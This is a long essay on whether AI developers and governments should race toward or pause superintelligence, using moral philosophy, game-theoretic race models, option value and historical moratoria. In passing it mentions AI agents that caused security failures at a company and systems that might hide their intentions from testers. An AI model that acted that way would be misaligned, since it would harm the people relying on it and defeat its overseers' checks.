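Even if refusing would change nothing, it might still be wrong to take part. The philosopher Jonathan Glover, in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. Later they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers are as hungry as before.

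Glover answers that tiny harms add up and that each bandit is responsible for his share. A developer therefore can't excuse itself by saying that it is one of many companies and speeds up the race only a little. The excuse that another company would take its place is different. If one bandit stays at home, the villagers keep a hundred beans between them, but if another bandit is waiting to replace him, they keep none. Glover thought that in cases like this the reasons for refusing come mostly from side effects, such as the example that refusing sets for others.

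In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. It would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong, even though each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if omitting it would have changed nothing. If two developers are both about to launch systems that would each kill everyone, neither can excuse its launch by saying the other would launch anyway, because everyone would live if both held back.

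Parfit's principle has less force against a developer who says that its launch would make things better. If A's system is one percentage point less likely to kill everyone than the one its successor would launch, A differs from the second gunman, whose shot did the victim no good. In a world of eight billion people, that difference is 80 million expected lives. A developer who believed that figure and refused only to keep its own hands clean would be putting its conscience ahead of a great many people.

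Bernard Williams discussed a similar choice on a smaller scale in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist with poor health and a family to support, is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he turns it down, the job will probably go to someone who would pursue the research more eagerly. A utilitarian would tell George to take it, since his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams objected that a utilitarian who reasons this way treats George's deepest convictions as one more item to weigh, and ignores people's special responsibility for what they do themselves.

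George could at least reduce the danger by working slowly. A company that has to stay among the leading developers can't, so it must rely on being more careful instead. Outsiders can check a company's care less easily than its speed, and the company has billions of dollars at stake in whether it is judged careful.

Williams thought that integrity could sometimes be outweighed. In a companion case, soldiers will shoot twenty captives unless a traveller called Jim shoots one himself, which would save the other nineteen. Williams thought that Jim should probably do it. But the captives are begging Jim to accept, whereas most people have never asked an AI company to launch a superintelligence before a worse company does.

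Carlsmith gives another reason for dropping out, which doesn't depend on what one refusal achieves. A developer may want to follow the policy it hopes everyone in its position would follow, even if it doesn't expect them to. This reasoning fits Parfit's gunmen well, since everyone is safe if both adopt the policy, but less well if one careful developer leaves and the reckless ones stay.

Joseph Rotblat faced this choice during the Second World War. He worked on the atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one, and he believed that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. His reason for taking part therefore depended on a rival. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, he asked to leave the Manhattan Project, and he left Los Alamos on Christmas Eve.

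As far as anyone can tell, his departure did not delay the bomb. By the formula above, he gained nothing by leaving, but the justification for his work was gone. In 1942 Germany had given up on building a bomb during the war, so for about two years the Allied scientists had been competing with a rival that was making little effort to build one. A developer that points to a dangerous competitor could be making the same mistake, and it has less incentive than anyone to find out.

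Most of Rotblat's colleagues stayed on the Manhattan Project. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled that the most common reason was scientific curiosity. Many wanted to see whether the bomb would work before they joined any debate about its use. They tested it on July 16, 1945, and the United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks later.

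## When one actor's restraint depends on what rivals do

The formula for refusing treats the rival's plans as fixed, but a rival might respond to A's slowdown by slowing down too, or by speeding up to take advantage of it. Game theorists use two standard stories to explain the difference.

In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects in separate rooms. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. Each suspect serves less time by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve five years when they could have served one.

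In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each does best by hunting whatever he expects the other to hunt, so both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are stable outcomes. Neither has a reason to betray a partner who is hunting the stag, but each has to trust that the other will hunt it.

### Which game the AI race resembles

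Carlsmith thinks people too readily assume that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, a government believes the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If neither rushes and humanity survives, the resulting world order lies somewhere between one run by the government and one run by its rival.

If the government's own victory counts as 1 and extinction as 0, then when the rival waits, rushing is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.9 times the value of the shared outcome. Waiting is therefore better if the government values the shared outcome at more than about 56% of the value of its own victory.

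The remaining numbers in the table are illustrative. The shared outcome is worth the average of the two victories, and if both actors rush, they are equally likely to finish first.

| What the government believes | If the rival waits | If the rival rushes | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's victory is worth 0 | Wait 0.45, rush 0.50 | Wait 0, rush 0.25 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A rival's victory is worth 0.5 | Wait 0.68, rush 0.50 | Wait 0.20, rush 0.35 | Stag hunt |
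| As above, but if both rush, both launch and either system can fail | Wait 0.68, rush 0.50 | Wait 0.20, rush 0.15 | Waiting is always best |

With these numbers, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only for a government that values its rival's victory at less than about 11% of its own victory, and so considers losing nearly as bad as extinction.

In the stag hunt, the government should wait if it thinks the rival is at least 46% likely to wait. If it values the rival's victory at 0.2 instead of 0.5, that threshold rises to 84%. One side's restraint can therefore lead the other to wait too, if it raises the other's confidence above the threshold. Carlsmith adds that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because two governments that each assume the other will race will both race.

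Restraint gives a rival the lead only if that rival would rush regardless, which it might do without being reckless. Suppose the rival agrees with everything in the second row except the risk of building first, which it puts at 30% instead of 50%. Rushing is then worth 0.70 to it, slightly more than waiting. Evidence that others are willing to wait wouldn't change this rival's mind, but evidence that its own system is dangerous might.

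### The first race model

Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team has a capability level and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow the team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and its system avoids disaster with probability s. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them.

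Suppose two teams can see each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). If it cuts its own precautions just enough to overtake, it can expect s − Δ. The leader can therefore be careful only up to

s = Δ / e

because the runner-up would overtake a more careful leader. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the winner's system is safe only 30% of the time. Halving the enmity doubles that to 60%. Two equally capable teams take no precautions at all.

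Surprisingly, information about capabilities makes the race in the paper's model more dangerous. In one example, two teams have full enmity and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. If neither knows any capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the average risk rises to about 67%, because a team that knows its rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Developers who publish their progress to build trust could therefore make a race more dangerous, unless they also show that they have slowed down.

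### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

In the 2016 model, losing the race at full enmity is just as bad as a catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and finds that selfish states might choose to pause.

In the model, two states each decide whether to race or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses is slower but completely safe. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, and both states lose C in a catastrophe. If the two states are equal and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

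The figures below come from the paper's formulas, for two equal states.

| Conditions | Pausing is best if the rival pauses and C is above | Pausing is best even if the rival races and C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, a C of 1.6 means that the drop from defeat to catastrophe is 1.6 times the drop from victory to defeat. Below 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, which the paper calls the world of "Trust". Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

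If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races. Suppose the front-runner would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, and C is 2. The front-runner then does best to pause even if the other state races. If the front-runner pauses, the other state does best to race, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

The paper makes pausing look better than it is by assuming that a pause removes all the risk. It also treats the decision as a single choice between a full pause and a race. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 call for a prohibition. The paper cites opinion polls, open letters, safety summits and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as evidence that states increasingly fear a catastrophe, but Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Polls are also weak evidence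 of how heads of government judge the danger, which is what matters for the thresholds.

### Why a pause gets harder to police

Even governments that agree to pause may later be tempted to cheat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower makes most of its progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up.

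During a joint pause, both countries keep adding chips, and in the model their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that began cheating after one year could reach the level where the leader paused in 8.6 months, and one that began after two years could reach it in 5.7 months. By then the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed, but the leader has less than half as long to notice and respond as it did at the start of the pause.

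In Gan's main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 from an open race. If the other country catches the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheater gets only 1.0. Cheating no longer has an advantage over cooperating once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%. As the time available to catch a cheater shrinks, inspectors need more resources to maintain that chance, and the cost to each country rises from 0.86 at the start to 1.80 after two years. By then the cost exceeds the 1.5 that each country gains by not racing, so both would rather let the agreement lapse.

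| Variation on the example | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Countries take two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both do equal safety research under the agreement | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Gan also estimates how much risk a pause would remove. A full-speed race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time in the model. A 12-month pause lowers that to 29% if only the leader pauses and to 27% if both countries do, so the leader can get almost all the benefit of the first year without an agreement. Longer pauses need an agreement because the leader can't safely stop alone for more than 12 months. A joint pause of two years lowers the risk to 7%.

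These low figures hold only if the danger ends when the first country finishes its system. If the second country goes on to complete its own, the risk is 94% after the leader's solo pause and 79% after the two-year joint pause. Governments planning a pause would therefore also have to plan for what the second country does afterwards.

Gan assumes that the pause is a prisoner's dilemma and uses illustrative payoffs. In the example, a country that cheats alone runs a 20% risk of catastrophe. If it believed the risk was above 34%, cheating would be worth less to it than cooperating, even without inspectors. Convincing a government that the danger is real can therefore partly replace inspections.

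But extreme danger can also undermine an agreement, because the threat to restart is no longer credible. When Gan uses the much higher risks from the rest of the model, the leader would at first let a cheating rival win rather than join a race that would probably kill everyone. Safety research makes the threat credible after about six months, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

### Convincing a rival

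A government that means to wait still has to convince its rival that it will. A promise to wait is weak evidence, even in a stag hunt, because a government that intends to rush would make the same promise. In the second row of the first table, a government that rushes gets 0.50 if its rival waits and 0.35 if its rival rushes, so it gains by persuading its rival to wait.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine which promises a rival could believe. By restraint they mean that the United States would build powerful AI but not use it to threaten other countries' survival, which is different from a pause. If such a promise convinced China that losing the race would leave it with 30% of the value of winning instead of nothing, the threshold for a mutual pause in Roussel and colleagues' model would fall from 1.6 to 0.8.

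Patell and Guest compare several kinds of costly signal. A country can accept a loss immediately or commit itself to accepting one later, but an aggressive country would do either to avoid being attacked before it was strong enough to dominate. A country can also stake its reputation on a public promise, but reputation may not matter much to a country that no longer needs anyone's cooperation. They are more hopeful about signals in which a country gives up something it can recover only by keeping its word, such as assets held in escrow. Even then, the assets might be worth little compared with world domination, and a later president might not share the intentions of the one who made the promise.

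The same reasoning applies to companies. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. These past sacrifices are some evidence of what the company values, but they don't increase what Anthropic would lose by racing next year. Outsiders can check a pause while it is happening if the company lets them in, which is an advantage over a promise about future conduct.

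### Refusals, pledges and agreements

A developer that refuses unconditionally doesn't need to persuade anyone, but it gives up its influence over rivals that would have stopped in exchange. A conditional pledge, in which a developer promises to stop if the others do, keeps that influence and doesn't hold the developer back if the others race. But two developers can each sincerely make this pledge and both carry on, so they need a date or a number of signatures that triggers the pause.

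Suppose five developers each have an independent 80% chance of signing a pledge to pause. If the pause begins only when all five sign, it happens 33% of the time. If four signatures are enough, it happens 74% of the time, but the fifth developer may then be free to race. Under either rule, each developer's signature decides whether the pause happens about 41% of the time. A single developer can therefore matter much more by signing a pledge than by dropping out when a rival is a month behind.

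Each party's choice matters most before it signs a binding agreement. After that, a party that changes its mind can't simply resume development, as long as the others can detect a violation and respond in time.

### The physicists who tried to keep fission secret

In February 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. He warned that uranium might release enough neutrons to sustain an explosive chain reaction, and he raised the idea of keeping such results out of the journals. Joliot-Curie's team published its evidence for the neutrons in March.

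Szilard and Enrico Fermi had found the same thing at Columbia University, and they asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers while Szilard's allies sought agreement abroad. British physicists were willing to cooperate. In April Joliot-Curie refused, partly because American newspapers had already reported related work. Szilard and Fermi then let the journal publish their papers, and the French team published an estimate of more than three neutrons per split atom. Before the end of the month, German physicists had written to their government about the military possibilities.

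The pledge depended on everyone joining, so one refusal was enough to end it. Joliot-Curie had reason to doubt that secrecy would work, since any good laboratory could repeat the experiment, but his refusal also made the others' silence pointless.

Secrecy succeeded in 1940, after war had begun. When two Americans published the discovery of the element neptunium that June, British scientists protested. The physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on uranium to a committee, which could hold them back. An author who stayed silent then had less reason to worry that a competitor would publish first. Louis Turner's paper on how ordinary uranium might yield a new nuclear fuel was not published until 1946.

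Columbia also withheld its finding that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons and can therefore be used in a reactor. German physicists measured impure graphite, concluded that it was unsuitable and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the German work.

The secrecy around fission research didn't stop anyone from building a bomb, and its organisers hoped it would help their own side build one first. It also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American work on fission had vanished from the journals. He inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. An AI company that suddenly stops publishing might alarm its rivals in the same way, even if it has stopped because it is pausing development.

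### What happened after the pledges of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic adopted the first without waiting for anyone else, a commitment Nolan (2026) reported the same day in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Employees of AI companies supported the cause in the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which doesn't bind their employers.

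So one company's closest rival copied its pledge within days. But admitting evaluators reduces a company's lead only slightly, which makes it much easier to copy than a pause. The pauses are weaker evidence that restraint spreads. OpenAI paused after security failures by its own agents, so it would probably have done so regardless of what Anthropic did.

Anthropic's November delay is a better test because no incident caused it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. These limits would apply to everyone, and proposing them doesn't by itself slow OpenAI down. Anthropic's delay is partial, since it is continuing smaller-scale research.

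Amodei once relied on example alone, but he now argues that only a law can ensure that companies comply widely. His proposals include risk assessments before each new training run, mandatory outside testing and a regulator with the power to ban the release of models that are too dangerous. Such a law would remove an American company's fear that American rivals will race ahead while it waits, but not its fear that Chinese rivals will.

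Governments have moved more slowly. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government called it an "AI Dialogue". On November 10 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

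Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump said the same day that the United States opposed global regulation that could control the technology. Neither government has announced a limit on how fast its companies may develop AI.

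An incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, such as one country mistaking a runaway system for an attack. But it would do much less to show each side that the other is willing to wait, because it wouldn't let inspectors count chips or check training runs.

Washington also tightened its restrictions on technology exports to China in the days before the summit, and China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. In Gan's model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, which would give the United States longer to respond if China broke an agreement. But slowing China might also convince it that the United States intends to win the race, in which case the two countries may never reach an agreement.

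## Whether waiting keeps the choice open

Many supporters of a pause argue that when nobody knows whether building or refusing is the bigger mistake, humanity should risk refusing, because it can change its mind later. Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later "option value", which can be large, small or zero, and they have worked out when it exists.

### Where option value comes from

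The idea goes back to the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They considered land that a developer could either clear permanently or leave alone, when nobody yet knew how valuable it would be in its natural state.

OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest. Keeping the forest for good is worth 320 if it turns out to contain valuable genetic information and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for now and turning it into farmland later is worth 140 either way. If the two outcomes are equally likely (an illustrative assumption), promising to keep the forest forever is worth 190 on average. Waiting to find out, and then keeping the forest only if it contains the valuable information, is worth 230 on average.

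The general formula appears in Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. Let H be the later benefit of holding back and G the later benefit of going ahead, both uncertain today. The option value is

E[max(H, G)] − max(E[H], E[G])

where E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. Someone who learns the truth before choosing gets the better option every time, while someone who chooses without learning gets only the option that is better on average. The difference is never negative, because people can ignore what they learn, and it doesn't depend on any dislike of risk. But it is zero if waiting teaches them nothing, or if nothing they could learn would change their choice.

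### An example with AI

Suppose the risk from AI is equally likely to be 12% or 1%, and never building it leaves humanity with a 10% risk from other causes. Waiting five years exposes humanity to half a percentage point of background risk and reveals which AI figure is correct. These figures are illustrative, and the example simply adds the risks together.

| Choice | Total risk if AI risk is 12% | Total risk if AI risk is 1% | Average |
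|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 12% | 1% | 6.5% |
| Never build | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Wait five years, then decide | 10% (don't build) | 1.5% (build) | 5.75% |

Waiting adds nothing in the 12% case because the risk of never building already includes those five years.

So waiting lowers the average risk by 0.75 percentage points, entirely because of what people learn. If nobody learned anything in those five years, humanity would still do best to build at the end of them, at a total risk of 7%. If the research gives the right answer less than about 86% of the time, building now is better than waiting. Safety tests may not be that reliable. In Bostrom's model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk, so a system with a 12% risk would pass a single test 88% of the time.

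Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Some of what people want to know about AI fits this assumption, since researchers can study today's systems during a pause. But if they can learn whether a system is dangerous only by studying the finished system, they could wait five years without building it and learn very little. Option value would then favour building the system and pausing before its launch, as Bostrom recommends, unless building it is already irreversible.

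### People who die during the wait

The example counts only extinction. Humanity can change its mind after five years of waiting, but about 300 million people will have died by then, and for them the wait will have been as irreversible as a failed launch. Waiting's advantage of 0.75 percentage points amounts to 60 million expected lives among people now alive. If a launch today would save more than about a fifth of the 300 million, waiting leads to more deaths among people now alive than it prevents.

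More people die during a longer delay. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040. At the present rate, about 800 million people would die before then.

Supporters of waiting can reply that new treatments would come too late for most of these people anyway, and that extinction would also take away all future generations. The second reply is stronger, but it is a reason to give extinction more weight, and the deaths would still be irreversible. The OECD describes the same problem in climate policy, where spending too early permanently wastes money and acting too late causes irreversible warming. Since both choices can have irreversible effects, the irreversibility of one can't settle the matter.

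### Pauses that don't end

Matthew Barnett argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that a temporary ban could easily become a lasting one. In 2023, he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal limits that have no fixed end date and delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

Barnett describes three ways this could happen. Governments could ban advanced AI, as many have banned human cloning. They could keep extending a short pause, as Germany did after it suspended some nuclear power in 2011 for what was supposed to be three months. Or they could set safety standards so strict that no developer could meet them. Building a nuclear plant is legal in the United States, for example, but nuclear capacity there has barely grown since 1990. He expects a pause on AI to be extended by default, because nobody knows how to prove that a system isn't hiding its intentions.

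Bostrom suggests that decision makers could also postpone a launch forever for a psychological reason, like a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. They could do this even without being inconsistent. If whoever is in charge is healthy and expects to live for decades, they may reasonably prefer to wait, and by the time they are old, younger people with the same preference will have replaced them.

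In the worked example, let q be the chance that the pause becomes permanent even though the research shows that AI risk is only 1%. The average risk of waiting, in percentage points, is then

5.75 + 4.25 × q

which passes the 6.5 points of building now when q is about 18%. A pause that merely overruns does much less damage. It could last 20 years in total before building now would have been better. Barnett's range of 10% to 50% is not an estimate of q, since it includes bans that eventually end and bans that remain because the danger is real.

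One reply is that nobody could keep up a permanent pause. Barnett himself thinks a very long pause would probably require a global police state, because computing keeps getting cheaper and any country that broke the ban could become immensely rich. He compares the problem to tax havens, which governments have failed to eliminate although most of them would gain from doing so. Bostrom also expects competition to prevent endless postponement in most cases, but he worries more about a single dominant power or an international body with broad discretion. If he is right, the most effective bans are also the most likely to last longer than they are needed.

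Carlsmith suggests designing the pause so that it ends. Laws could include sunset clauses, so that they expire unless legislators renew them. Regulators could also approve AI development in stages, so that no official has to make one frightening decision to restart everything. These measures put the burden on people who want to extend a pause rather than end it. But Germany's moratorium showed that a deadline doesn't guarantee a pause will end.

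Carlsmith also separates having the ability to pause from using it. He wants governments to start "building the brakes", such as ways to monitor large computing centres, so that they can stop if the risks look worse. Option value supports this more clearly than it supports an immediate pause, because brakes take time to build and a government that has them can still choose to continue development. The risk is that people will use the brakes for reasons other than safety. Barnett expects workers who fear for their jobs, among others, to support a ban and try to keep it in place.

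### Stored-up computing power

If governments stop companies from training larger models but leave the rest of the industry alone, chips will keep improving and researchers will keep finding ways to do more with them. When the pause ends, developers could use all of these advances at once. People in AI policy call this stored-up capacity an "overhang".

The jump in AI capability after a pause could be very large. Suppose the price of computing halves every two and a half years and the amount needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. After a five-year pause, the same money would buy about 700 times as much effective computing. Developers might go straight to much more powerful systems, with no chance to learn from mistakes made with intermediate ones. In the worked example, the benefit of waiting would disappear if the restart raised AI risk in the favourable case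 from 1% to more than 2.5%.

Barnett adds that governments would see this jump coming and might refuse to lift the pause because of it, so the overhang also makes a permanent ban more likely. In the most extreme case Bostrom considers, the pause lasts until consumer hardware can run a dangerous system, and after that nobody can enforce the pause.

The figure of 700 is probably too high, because researchers would make slower progress if they couldn't run large experiments. Governments could also raise the training limit gradually. But if they doubled it every six months, they would need almost five more years to release a 700-fold overhang, so a five-year pause would become a ten-year slowdown. They could also reduce the overhang by restricting chip production, although better algorithms are much harder to restrict. This objection therefore counts most against a pause that covers only the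 training of large models. It counts less against a broader slowdown, but that requires more intrusive enforcement.

### When others close the option

Waiting keeps the choice open only if nothing else removes it. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic during the five years could leave nobody to build advanced AI. The worked example includes this risk in the half percentage point it counts against waiting, but if those years were more than two and a half times as dangerous as assumed, building now would be better. One reply is that five years is short compared with the century over which Carlsmith's background risk adds up to 10%. This reply is convincing for short pauses but much less so for long ones.

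Less severe events can also partly close the option. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* stresses that reversibility comes in degrees and that people who delay sometimes miss an opportunity. The companies that lead today may be more careful than those that will lead in five years, though if they are less careful, waiting leads to a better opportunity.

A single developer is most likely to lose the option because a rival builds first. *The Suicide Region* (2025) applies the mathematics of investment options to the race for advanced AI and finds that the race destroys the value of waiting. It argues that developers will wait only if they bear enough of the cost of a disaster themselves, and calculates the legal liability needed. But liability is a weak deterrent when the risk is extinction, because no court would be left to enforce it. Governments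 would have to make developers pay for the risk in advance, for example through compulsory insurance, which Barnett also favours as an alternative to a pause.

### Four restraints on technology

People on both sides appeal to earlier moratoria. The table gives four cases, two of which ended quickly.

| Restraint | What happened | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, July 1974 | Ended after seven months, at the Asilomar conference | No accepted estimate |
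| US pause on funding for gain-of-function research, October 2014 | Ended after 38 months, in December 2017 | No accepted estimate |
| German nuclear moratorium, March 2011 | Meant to last three months, but led to the closure of every reactor by April 2023 | About 1,100 deaths a year |
| Delays to Golden Rice, from the early 2000s | Approved for farming in the Philippines in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024 | 1.4 million life-years in India by 2014 |

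The recombinant DNA moratorium probably did very little harm. It covered only certain experiments, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued rules for the field, which it relaxed over the next few years as fears faded. The first medicine from this research was human insulin made by bacteria, which American regulators approved in 1982. Even if the moratorium delayed it by the full seven months, diabetics already had insulin from animals.

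Gain-of-function research gives viruses new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to study them. The 2014 pause on this research initially stopped 21 projects, but officials later exempted ten. Critics said it slowed preparations for pandemics, while supporters said it reduced the chance of a laboratory accident causing one. Both effects are hard to measure because they depend on rare events. Lifting a restraint need not be final, since President Trump ordered a new pause in May 2025 after the first was lifted.

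The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha compared Germany's actual electricity production with an estimate of what its plants would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Their 2019 working paper, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, found that coal replaced much of the lost nuclear power and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. It put the total cost at roughly $12 billion a year, far more than any plausible benefit from avoiding nuclear accidents and waste. The version published in 2022 gave a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion. The estimated number of deaths depends on assumptions about how deadly small increases in pollution are and whether Germany would have closed coal plants instead of reactors. Most of the uncertainty is about how much harm the extra coal did, rather than whether it did any.

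The Golden Rice estimate is weaker. Scientists engineered this rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, because a lack of vitamin A blinds and kills many children in poor countries. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated in *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014) that India had lost about 1.4 million life-years to delay since 2002. But a version with much more beta-carotene appeared only in 2005, and Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued in *Disembedding Grain* (2017) that breeders still hadn't produced a variety that grew well enough for farmers. If they are right, opponents of the rice caused only part of the delay. The estimate also assumes that many farmers would have grown the rice and that the neediest families would have eaten it.

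### Why two ended and two did not

The scientists who called for the 1974 moratorium wanted to do the research themselves, so they had good reason to agree on rules and resume. During the 2014 pause, the American government asked an advisory board to assess the risks, and officials could exempt useful projects while the review went on. Both restraints were narrow, and influential people in each field wanted them to end.

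Germany also reviewed its reactors, and in May 2011 the government's reactor safety commission reported that they were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and power failures. Parliament still voted the next month to close them all. The plants' owners were large companies with a strong interest in keeping them open, but they eventually got only compensation, about €2.4 billion. A powerful industry therefore doesn't guarantee that a pause will end.

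Germany is an imperfect example of a temporary pause that became permanent, though. In 2002 an earlier government had passed a law to phase out nuclear power, and Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before the Fukushima accident. The moratorium returned Germany to a policy that a large anti-nuclear movement had wanted for decades. Germans could also get electricity from other sources, and nobody could identify which deaths the extra pollution had caused.

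Each country had to approve Golden Rice separately, and opponents could challenge each approval in court, so there was no single moratorium that a government could lift. Regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States all found the rice safe to eat in 2017 and 2018, but their findings did little to get it to the children who needed it.

Bostrom thinks a pause on AI is more likely to last if it comes from a mass movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials introduce it for practical reasons. The German and American cases fit this. A ban won by public campaigning would resemble Germany's moratorium more than Asilomar, unless AI researchers designed the conditions for resuming and wanted to meet them.

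History doesn't provide a reliable value for q, the chance that a pause continues after good news. Barnett lists several bans that became permanent, but some of them remain because the danger is still there. Another of his examples, the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, collapsed in 1961 when the Soviet Union resumed testing, two years before a treaty banned tests above ground. The 18% threshold should be compared with how often a restraint survives evidence that the technology is safe enough. Golden Rice is a fairly clear case of such survival, Germany is an arguable one, and recombinant DNA is the best counterexample. Four well-known examples are too few to give a frequency, but they are enough to make it unwise to assume that q is well below 18%.

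## Whether not building imposes a risk on anyone

Suppose that launching superintelligence now and waiting ten years would lead to the same number of expected deaths. A developer that cared only about the total would have no reason to prefer either option. Many people would say the developer should wait, because a failed launch kills people, while waiting only lets them die of other causes. A critic who says that a developer gambles with other people's lives by refusing to build has to say whether the difference between killing and letting die matters.

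### Killing and letting die

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* discusses a similar case from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto another track, where it would hit five others. If killing were no worse than letting die, the bystander could do either. Kamm thinks the bystander clearly must not turn it.

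Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by a person's role in the sequence of events that leads to the harm. People do harm if they start the sequence or keep it going when it would have stopped, and they allow harm if they remove an obstacle in its way or fail to stop it. A builder whose system kills people has started a new sequence, while an abstainer fails to stop sequences, such as heart disease, that were already under way. Foot held that people's rights against interference are generally stronger than their rights to be helped.

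In *Killing and Starving to Death*, Rachels argued that letting people die is just as bad as killing them. His best-known argument compares two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Jones seems no better than Smith, so Rachels concluded that killing isn't in itself worse than letting someone die, and that typical killings are worse for other reasons.

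Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defended the view that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Smith and Jones can be equally wicked even if this view is right. Entering a home without permission is easier to justify for the police than for a neighbour, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by a neighbour. Similarly, a developer that held back a safe cure out of spite could be as blameworthy as one that launched recklessly, even though launching would need a stronger justification than holding back.

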